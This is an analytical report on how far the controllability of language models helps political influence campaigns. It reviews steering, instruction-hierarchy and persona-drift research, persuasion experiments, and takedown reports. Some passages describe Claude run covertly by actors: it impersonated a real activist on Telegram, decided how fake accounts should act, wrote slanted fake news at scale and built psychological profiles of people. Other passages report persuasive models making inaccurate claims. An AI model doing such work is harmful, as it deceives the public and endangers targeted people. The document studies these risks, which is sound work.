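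Those behaviour scores came from questions where the models chose between two answers. When Raj had the models write freely, the results were much weaker. Sycophancy changed as intended, scoring 1.35 out of 4 with negative steering, 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering towards refusal did not increase it, and steering away from it lowered the score only from 2.62 to 2.25. Steering in either direction on hallucination increased the amount of made-up information. In 12 of 288 sets of answers, at least one answer never ended. A campaign needs finished text, so scores from two-option questions probably overstate what CAA could do for it.

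The method also works better for some traits than for others. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. The best predictor of success was the distance between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, relative to the spread of individual activations (correlation 0.76). If this carries over to text the model writes, a trait with a clear opposite should be easier to steer than a vague one such as "sounds like a disappointed voter from a mining town".

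### Turning up the strength of an instruction

Written instructions are hard to adjust by degrees. Telling a model to be "slightly sarcastic" may produce too much sarcasm or none. *DIAL* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, describes a way to set the strength of an instruction with a number.

The idea is to compare the model's predictions with and without the instruction, then exaggerate or shrink the difference. If a word has probability *P*₀ without the instruction and *P*₁ with it, its new weight at adherence level *a* is

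*P*₀ × (*P*₁ / *P*₀)ᵃ

Suppose an instruction raises a word's probability from 10% to 20%. Level 0.5 gives the word a weight of about 14%, level 1 gives 20%, and level 2 gives 40%. The weights of all words are then rescaled to add up to 100%. Calculating this directly requires running the model twice for every token. DIAL instead trains a small add-on that edits the model's activations to get a similar result in one run, and it also works for instructions that weren't in its training data.

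The add-on gave smooth control over seven personas left out of the training. Gemma-2-9B's persona score, out of 100, rose from 12 with no instruction to 76 at level 1 and 91 at level 2, but writing the instruction in the prompt alone scored 92.5. The add-on was most useful when combined with a prompt, on models that responded less strongly to the prompt alone. Adding it to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B from 77 to 90 and Phi-4-14B from 64 to 78. The personas mostly described a manner, such as being humorous, so they are simpler than an invented citizen with a job, a home town and a history of opinions.

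The gains were smaller for checkable instructions, such as answering in a fixed format. On a test of 541 prompts, Gemma satisfied every instruction in 73% of prompts with ordinary prompting and 77% with the add-on at level 2. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 74% to 78% at level 0.5 but fell to 71% at level 2, and Qwen never improved. High levels could also make the writing less coherent. Miehling and colleagues found a similar limit with another method, which increases a model's attention to the instructions in its prompt. Past a certain strength, the answers got worse and the model followed instructions less well.

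A campaign that wants to publish automatically, as LKM did, needs reliability much higher than 77%. For now, most of the control in these experiments comes from prompts. On a standard test of steering towards a concept, scored from 0 to 2, prompting Gemma-2-9B scored 1.05 and a simple difference-of-averages vector scored 0.32. DIAL alone matched prompting, and the two together scored 1.20. An actor who can only prompt the model therefore misses some fine control but still has the strongest simple method.

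### The instruction hierarchy

A model often receives instructions from several parties, and those instructions can conflict. For example, an operator might require answers in French while a user asks for English. The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of the parties that determines whose instruction the model should follow. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that applying this ranking is a different skill from instruction following, since a model can be good at carrying out instructions and still obey the wrong party.

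Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, ranking the provider's message first, then the user's, then text from tools such as a search engine. OpenAI later added a level for the operator between the provider and the user. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the ranking by elimination. It starts with every possible answer and removes those that break the provider's rules, then those that break the operator's instructions, then the user's, and so on. The model should ignore any instruction that would remove every remaining answer. In the example above, no answer can be only in French and also only in English, so the model should answer only in French.

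To train GPT-5-Mini to do this, Guo and colleagues wrote simple high-ranking rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model then wrote lower-ranking messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, and revised them after each attempt. GPT-5-Mini earned a reward whenever it followed the rules. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so that it couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

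The average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people kept adapting their attacks, the model followed its rules 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. Its answers became modestly worse, beating those of an older model, o1, 66% of the time instead of 71%.

The effect on influence operations depends on where the actor ranks in the hierarchy. Someone typing into ChatGPT is near the bottom, so a stronger hierarchy helps OpenAI enforce its rules. An actor who builds a chatbot that poses as a voter is the operator, and ranks above the people the chatbot talks to. Training raised the model's score from 83% to 95% in a test of conflicts between operators and users, but left it at 86% in a test of conflicts between the provider and the operator. On those two tests, at least, the training increased operators' control over their users but not the provider's control over operators.

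Some of the training tasks also rewarded the model for keeping its instructions secret. That protects an honest company's product, but it would also stop a suspicious voter from tricking a fake voter into revealing its instructions. But the training made the model better at applying a written safety policy in its system prompt. With such a policy in place, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% before training to 0.7% after, so a provider that spells out its rules can still gain a lot from a stronger instruction hierarchy.

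Other models are less consistent. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight of them on conflicting instructions about format, wording and style. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others it made no difference where an instruction came from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes cases where a model internally gives an unsafe user request more weight than the system prompt that forbids it. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models are trained with fewer than five fixed ranks of instructions, and it is unclear whether they can handle more.

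With an open-weight model, the actor also writes the top-ranked message. The hierarchy then gives the actor's instructions priority over everyone else's, and the provider's rules still apply only to the extent that training has built them into the weights.

### Holding a persona

A chatbot posing as a citizen is useless to an influence campaign if it starts to sound like a helpful assistant. This was a serious problem with early chatbots. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself.

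*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven newer models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers tested the models at ten points in each conversation.

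The models drifted out of character in both settings, and faster during ordinary tasks. Their answers became more like those of the same model without a character, even though every conversation was well within the length the model could process. At first, a model playing a character was more likely to answer harmful requests than one without, but this difference shrank as the conversation went on. An influence operation that relies on a persona in a long conversation could therefore lose both the persona's voice and some of the model's willingness to answer harmful requests.

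How much drift matters depends on how the campaign works. The Kenyan actor who ordered tweets in batches of fifty could start a new conversation for each batch and restate the persona. Drift is more of a risk in long private chats, such as those in which Claude imitated an activist on Telegram.

A reminder may be enough to correct a model that drifts from its persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long programming sessions in which models that normally deny having preferences started naming a favourite programming language. The drift appeared early and in models from several providers. A single reminder restored the usual persona, although tests with placebo text suggest that almost any interruption might have helped. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models stayed close to their default persona in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional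 problems or the nature of AI. Both papers studied a model's default persona, so an invented citizen might not respond to reminders or emotional topics in the same way.

### Keeping to a political line

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) is the closest test of ordinary campaign writing. Four models small enough to run on a personal computer wrote replies to 180 Reddit discussions in eight personas, from far left to far right, each with its own tone. Some replies answered the original post, and others argued with a comment that had changed the poster's mind. The models wrote 11,520 replies and refused no requests.

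The models kept to their personas well, with typical scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for style, tone and political stance. The persona mattered more than the model. When arguing with a comment, the models stuck more closely to their assigned ideology and became more extreme. Depending on the model, 42–64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to original posts counted as extreme, compared with 69–85% of their replies to comments. This might be a problem for a campaign that wants to seem moderate.

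Sarcastic and condescending personas were less convincing once the judge could see the discussion they were replying to. The models also controlled length poorly. The target was about 300 characters, and 3–25% of replies to original posts and 20–59% of replies to comments came within 20% of it. These small models could hold a political position much more reliably than they could keep to the target length, so an actor using them would still need to trim or discard many replies.

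The fidelity scores may be unreliable because one of the four models, Qwen3-30B, judged all the replies, including its own, and no human checked them. Each reply was also a separate task, so the experiment shows that a model can take the same position 180 times from a fresh start, but not that it can keep one account believable across many posts, without contradictions about where the person lives or what they said last week.

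### Longer runs

Few experiments last as long as a real campaign. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents for 50 steps, running each set-up three times. Ten of the agents had system prompts instructing them to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag among the other forty, half of whom already leaned towards the campaign's side. The agents chose what to post and share, which is more realistic than answering a list of separate questions. But the audience members were also language models, and 50 steps is short compared with the hundreds of sessions in which the actor linked to the United Arab Emirates used Claude.

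Anthropic has tested whether a model can run a whole influence campaign by itself. According to Anthropic's *election safeguards update*, its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the models' ability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, describes two scenarios with 70 success criteria each. Mythos Preview still needed a person to direct most steps, and it couldn't manage personas and networks of accounts effectively without help. Anthropic has since repeated the test on a newer model, Mythos 5.1, so those weaknesses may no longer apply to its latest models.

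## Experiments on whether steered text persuades

A model can follow all of a campaign's instructions and still fail to persuade readers. To test whether such text persuades, researchers show people text from a model told to argue one side, then compare their views with those of people who saw no such argument. In most of these experiments, the text changes opinions, at least among people who read it. Steering the model more precisely adds a smaller and less consistent effect.

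### Propaganda written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) provides a baseline from December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns probably aligned with Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. The prompt contained a sentence or two with the original's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to show the style. Then 8,221 American adults read two articles each and said whether they agreed with the main points, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

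Among people who hadn't read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with its claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

About half of GPT-3's 4-point shortfall came from a failure of control. Two of its 18 articles never made the claim they were supposed to make, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%. A more controllable model would have avoided the problem, but a person skimming the drafts would also have caught it. Even with those two articles included, GPT-3 had raised agreement by 19 points.

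Agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda, with a prompt in better English and only the best of three articles on each topic. That figure is too high, because the researchers picked the best articles using survey results that a propagandist wouldn't have before publishing, and the highest-scoring of three articles usually scores well partly by luck. The effects are also large partly because few people had firm views on these claims, and participants answered right after reading an article that asserted them.

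In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) ran a similar survey using articles about the war in Ukraine that a real propaganda site published before and after it adopted AI. As Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the Russian-backed site published far more after the change, and its articles were no less persuasive. There was no sign that they became more persuasive.

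### Where obedience stops helping

Several of the largest experiments since then come from a group around Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2024 experiment in which 24 models wrote messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. Among 25,982 adults, a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points on a 100-point scale.

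The researchers then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict it. The only significant predictor was "task completion", a score out of 3 for whether a model wrote legibly, stayed on the topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that scored 2 or less had no estimated effect on readers, and persuasion rose steeply between 2.5 and 3.

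This is the most direct evidence that controllability matters for persuasion, but it also suggests that the benefit has a ceiling. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial models in the test, already had the maximum score. Neither was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a far smaller open-weight model, and no model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people. Models have therefore followed instructions well enough since at least 2024 for a campaign that wants a single persuasive message on the right subject. However, the score is crude because it combines grammar with how well a model followed instructions, and it doesn't measure whether a model can maintain a persona. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

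### Separating the levers

A model has more opportunity to persuade in a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,977 responses from 42,357 UK adults, across 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

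Two parts of the design are the closest existing test of what controllability adds, because they change how a model is steered but not its size or underlying knowledge. One is the prompt, which the researchers randomly assigned to each model from a set of eight. Different prompts told the model to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence, for example. The most basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

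The other is post-training for persuasion, which they did in two ways. They fine-tuned open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. They also trained a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn.

| What changed | Extra persuasion, in points | Persuasion without it |
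| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, on open-weight models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, on commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| "Facts and evidence" prompt instead of the basic one | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 | 8.5 |

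Steering mattered more than model size or personalisation. But the basic prompt had a persuasive effect of 8.3 points, almost four-fifths of what the best prompt achieved, and some of the elaborate prompts did worse than the basic one. The largest gain came from OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, but it is hard to interpret because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed. The newer version may follow instructions better, or it may argue differently.

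Few campaigns could copy the kind of control that the reward model provides. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's opinions before and after, and a campaign that sees only likes and shares doesn't have such data. An actor who did get the data could use a reward model with a commercial model, because choosing among several drafts doesn't require access to the model's weights. A cheap model could also be effective, since the reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

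These results measure how much extra steering, through prompts and post-training, adds to the persuasiveness of a model that already follows instructions. They still don't measure the value of controllability itself, because every model in the study could already argue for a position when told to. A model that couldn't would presumably have persuaded hardly anyone. Most new research on controllability would also offer a campaign this kind of extra steering.

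### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive prompt worked by getting the model to make more checkable claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell at the same time. The researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 78% were accurate with other prompts and 62% with the facts prompt. The reward model also lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by about 2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the average shift reached 15.9 points, and 30% of claims were inaccurate.

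The falsehoods looked more like a by-product of the persuasion than a cause of it, so propagandists' willingness to lie may not make their text more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it was no more persuasive than before, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A dishonest campaign's clearer advantage is that it can skip the fact-checking that a health charity using the same prompt would have to do.

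### Conversations about candidates

Policy opinions may be easier to change than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections. For the American experiment, they recruited 2,306 people and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts.

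The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. Bailey and Torres (2025) put this at roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. According to a news story republished by Brewminate, Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect".

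Telling the chatbots to stick to facts only partly worked. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warned that such chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when told to stay truthful.

Bailey and Torres describe the effects of AI persuasion as durable. Hackenburg's group found that 36% to 42% of the original shift in policy opinions remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. Later experiments found that much less remained after five to ten months, when AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

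### New tests in 2026

The advantage of the facts prompt has not replicated well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same prompt to seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the minimum wage or about college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the prompt made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. With the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect on the share of people taking its side rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0.

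With the facts prompt, the models cited more sources and numbers, as instructed, but this reduced GPT-5's persuasive effect by nearly half. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with this prompt in the first experiment, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. A campaign with perfect control over GPT-5 could therefore use the prompt recommended in the best earlier study and persuade fewer people than if it had just asked the model to be persuasive.

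The best way to change opinions may be a poor way to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and support the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The facts prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. Its gain of 16.2 points was still about two-thirds of the 23.7 points achieved by the best prompt, which let the model combine all the strategies. The gains came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause, which would suit a campaign trying to mobilise its existing supporters.

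*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to research the issues in advance. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. A coaching tool that showed debaters what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI had produced 294 words in under a second. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

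In a covert campaign, a fake citizen who answers a Telegram message with 300 words in under a second doesn't look like a real person. Participants in the experiment rated the AI as more human when its replies were slower and shorter. A campaign that hides a model behind a persona may therefore have to give up the speed and length that made AI better than expert persuaders, though it would still have the equivalent of a very good debater at a tiny fraction of the cost.

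### Short posts

Campaigns mostly produce posts and comments, and a single message persuades less than a conversation. In the 2025 *Levers* experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as much as a conversation with the same model did. Even that message was long for a social media post. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, a smaller study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found no clear benefit from either conversation or tailored messages.

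The experiment in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) more closely resembled an argument in the comments under a post. About 3,300 people in the US and UK wrote down a political opinion, and a model replied with a counterargument. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply used evidence or emotion, whether it was respectful and open to compromise, and whether it named a party.

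Steering an answer to be respectful, evidence-based, non-partisan and open to compromise roughly doubled the estimated chance of a high-quality reply, from 24% to 47%, but did not measurably change anyone's political attitudes. The experiment compared versions of an answer with each other, so receiving any answer might still have moved people a little. That comparison is still the relevant one for controllability, because it isolates the effect of controlling tone and argument. A campaign that only wants to start fights might still value steering, since disrespectful answers drew more disrespectful replies.

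Short AI-written posts can also pass as human, which helps a campaign even if they don't persuade anyone. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the 697 people in an earlier experiment by Spitale and colleagues couldn't tell GPT-3's tweets from real ones. They were also slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them.

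### What a few points mean

The pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by an average of about 4 points on a 100-point scale. That average could mean that everyone moved 4 points, or that one person in ten moved 40 and the rest didn't move. The number who change sides depends on how many started near the middle. If opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone moves 4 points, the 4% of people who started between 46 and 50 change sides.

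In the table, that shift decays at the rates found in Hackenburg's experiments, with about 40% left after a month and 14% after five to ten months.

| Time since reading | People who have changed sides, of 10,000 readers | Of 50 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 2 |
| One month | 160 | 0.8 |
| Five to ten months | 56 | 0.3 |

Real opinions on a heated subject often cluster at the extremes, which would lower the numbers. Even so, 160 votes could decide a close local election if the readers all lived there and voted as they answered. With 50 readers, the campaign has probably changed nobody's vote by the following month.

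The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much better steering adds. In the *Levers* experiments, the facts prompt raised persuasion from 8.3 to 10.6 points, which means about 230 more people changing sides among 10,000 readers, or one more among 50. Reaching another 10,000 readers would add about 830 people even with the basic prompt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive it is.

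### From the survey to the feed

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. Participants in the *Levers* study could leave after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average, so boredom wasn't a serious problem. But they had already set aside the time, while someone scrolling past a stranger's comment hasn't and may not finish the first sentence.

Nature Asia notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A covert campaign hides that intention, which could make people less guarded. But people may trust an unknown account or an invented newspaper less than a chatbot in a university study. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also found that people are harder to persuade when they think a model is politically biased. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

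Most of these experiments also measured a single exposure, whereas a campaign can reach the same people for months. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment on repeated exposure during the 2024 US elections. The researchers encouraged young adults to follow political video creators and used quizzes with rewards to keep them watching. Following progressive-minded creators moved participants' policy views to the left, so sustained exposure can shift opinion outside a survey. However, the creators were human and participants had chosen to follow them. Recommending the creators without the quiz rewards increased engagement only modestly.

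## What takedown reports say campaigns asked models to do

In most published cases, a model writes text and people decide what to do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early exception, a service that ran over a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook, apparently for paying clients. Each account had a persona with its own politics. When an account came across a real person's post, Claude decided whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, and wrote any comment. Claude also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting images.

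The Hacker News (2025), quoting Anthropic's report on the case, described at least four separate campaigns. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, while others talked to Europeans about energy security or backed politicians in Kenya. The service stored each persona as a structured record of its traits, past activity and themes, so that software could keep the account consistent from day to day. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the service seems to have prioritized moderate opinions and long-lasting accounts over virality. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind them.

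Running accounts this way takes a lot of control over the model. It has to answer with an action that software can carry out, stay in character as one of a hundred people and serve the right client, mostly without anyone reading its answers first. Many other requests in takedown reports need far less control. A model that wrote equally well but followed instructions less reliably would have forced some campaigns to change their plans and had little effect on others.

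The table sorts the requests into six types. The last column is inference, because the takedown reports don't compare models. Each judgement there depends on who would have caught a mistake and how hard it would have been to fix.

| Type of request | Example | Who or what could catch a mistake | Would a less controllable but equally fluent model have served? (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
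| Fixed format and volume | LKM's articles for about 70 fake news sites | The publishing software | Yes, with repeated attempts |
| Persona and style | Imitating a real activist on Telegram | The activist's contacts | Probably not in live chats, but yes for posts that staff read first |
| A standing political line | The doctrine file of an actor linked to UAE officials | The actor, when reading drafts | Yes, with more editing, but not for an agent working unattended |
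| Deciding which accounts act | The 2025 service with over 100 accounts | Usually nobody | Only with simpler rules or more supervision |
| Translation and editing | Russian state-media staff | An editor | Yes |
| Office work and code | Three Iranian propaganda institutions | The person who asked | Yes |

Most campaigns made several types of request, and the reports rarely give the number of each, so the table can't show which type was most common. In May 2024, OpenAI listed comments, articles, invented names and biographies, research, simple debugging, translation and proofreading among the tasks that campaigns had given its models. The list doesn't include deciding what accounts should do or keeping a doctrine across sessions. OpenAI only gave examples, but the list fits the idea that the requests needing the most control came later, as models improved.

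### Fixed formats and large batches

LKM, the French advertising agency, registered its fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all from one installation. The 8,913 articles average about 127 per site and carried the bylines of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts commented on the articles or shared them. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. According to Anthropic, LKM designed the articles to improve the sites' search rankings.

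Every article had to follow a fixed data structure, stay within length limits, and include internal links and formatted HTML. Suppose a model met each requirement 90% of the time, and that the failures were independent. Only 66% of its articles would meet all four, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. A short program can count characters and links, reject a faulty article and request another, so staff wouldn't have to repair the rest by hand. LKM would then have needed about 13,600 attempts to get its 8,913 articles, compared with about 9,300 if the model met each requirement 99% of the time. Because running a model is cheap compared with paying staff, the less reliable model would have cost somewhat more.

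LKM also needed articles to have the intended political slant, which a simple program can't check. It had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences, add politics to nonpolitical stories, and move stories into unrelated regions without their original context. The sites focused on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and had no consistent ideology. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region.

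Anthropic suspects that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but could not confirm it. It reports a heavy focus on Congo, with 318 articles that mostly supported the government's position. Those articles are under 4% of the total, so the suspicion is based more on the coordinated publishing and on the network's early followers, most of whom had ties to Congo.

A model that always took the same side would have been useless for much of this work. A campaign that OpenAI described in June 2025 also used ChatGPT to argue both for and against American tariffs. But arguing an assigned side doesn't take especially precise control, and even GPT-3 usually managed it in the 2021 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues. LKM needed a model that would argue either side, though more precise control would probably have added little.

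One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, automated a smaller operation. A custom program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 prompts for an image generator, all for invented news in Bengali. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its rivals of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operation then turned the text into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, and a second program scheduled YouTube uploads at least a month ahead. The actor wanted the news "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of it.

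The actor used 29 Claude accounts in turn and generated at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. Those totals are exactly what 100 full batches would contain. Anthropic may have calculated them from the number of batches, so they aren't evidence that Claude always returned the right number of items. As with LKM, the program could have repeated the request whenever a batch was incomplete, but good, simple Bengali was harder to replace.

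The Kenyan actor asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time, with a character count for each, sometimes inside a small tool for copying them all at once. Many praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The actor chose the topics, talking points and hashtags in advance, and often supplied 50 drafts for Claude to make more natural. Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly helped the actor produce more tweets and make them look authentic. A model that returned too few tweets would have been only slightly less useful, because the actor could have asked for the rest.

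Very short comments leave even less to control. In the Philippines, a marketing company called Comm&Sense had ChatGPT read political posts, suggest themes for replies and then write many comments for each theme, usually ten words or fewer. A campaign probably from China produced 220 comments for a TikTok video smearing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. As OpenAI noted, the video displayed 199 comments in total, so most of the visible discussion was probably artificial. Some of those comments could have been a few words too long without making any difference.

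One group of accounts in OpenAI's June 2026 report asked for political cartoons that showed Donald Trump but nothing representing China or its leader, Xi Jinping. Mistakenly publishing a mocking picture of Xi would embarrass a pro-Chinese campaign. But anyone who checked the cartoon before posting it would notice him, so the campaign needs a model that reliably follows this restriction only if it posts cartoons unchecked.

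### Personas and a stolen identity

The actors who imitated an activist on Telegram belonged to a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). They copied the activist's personal account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. Then they told it, in Persian, that it was now the activist. As far as Anthropic knows, the man's contacts didn't realise AI was involved in their conversations. The actors also used the impersonation accounts to send a fake breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

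In a live chat, one bad reply may be enough to expose the impersonation. Suppose 2% of a model's replies sound wrong to someone who knows the activist. Over 50 replies, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only 0.2% of replies sound wrong, the chance falls to about 10%. These rates are invented, and a friend might forgive an odd message. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models tend to drift out of character in long conversations. Some of the contacts were also in Iran, where they had good reason to worry about who was writing to them.

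With a less controllable model, someone would therefore probably have had to read each reply before sending it. That person would have had to know Persian and the activist's habits, and would have slowed the conversation down. Anthropic doesn't say how long the conversations lasted or whether any contact became suspicious, so it isn't clear how well Claude did.

The same network used Claude for work that depended more on analysis than on imitation. It collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. From 51,944 archived messages, it built psychological profiles of dozens of individuals, probably to tailor what it sent them. Although these profiles are among the most alarming things in the case, they provide little evidence about the value of controllability, because an analyst can check a profile before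 using it and an occasional formatting mistake doesn't ruin it.

Other invented people had much simpler roles. The network promoted the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, the NCRI's president, with talking avatars that looked like average Iranians and only had to deliver a script. The data-centre campaign in OpenAI's June 2026 report used personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. Each had to sound convincing in a short message, and staff could discard messages that didn't. Posts like these depend more on a model's fluency than on its ability to stay in character for weeks.

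### Doctrine files and shared memory

A model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones unless the software around it supplies one, so a campaign that wants to keep the same political line for months has to restate it each time. The actor linked to UAE officials automated that step by putting the doctrine file against the Muslim Brotherhood in the set-up of a private platform, where Claude played a persona called "Deadshot". The file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

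Under this one doctrine, the actor ran five lines of work:

- a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, which the actor also funded
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human-rights reports written for the state
- testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE
- files on journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament
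- files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

The testimony used the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights organisation so that it would seem to come from independent local witnesses. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether it was delivered. Its list of general trends includes ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but in describing this case, Anthropic says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its audience.

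The actor kept the same doctrine for hundreds of sessions, which suggests that they found it useful but doesn't show how often Claude strayed from it. Much of the output was the kind of document someone would read before passing on. If Claude had mentioned the UAE in a speech, the actor could have found the name with a simple text search. A less controllable model would have meant more editing, but the actor could probably still have produced the speeches and files. This is less clear for the posts for 300 accounts, because reading all of them would have taken much longer.

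Several people in the MEK-aligned network shared an AI agent. Each person's workspace had long-term memory files, which they updated with banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One person loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for the others to reuse. The agent could then keep producing content without someone directing every session.

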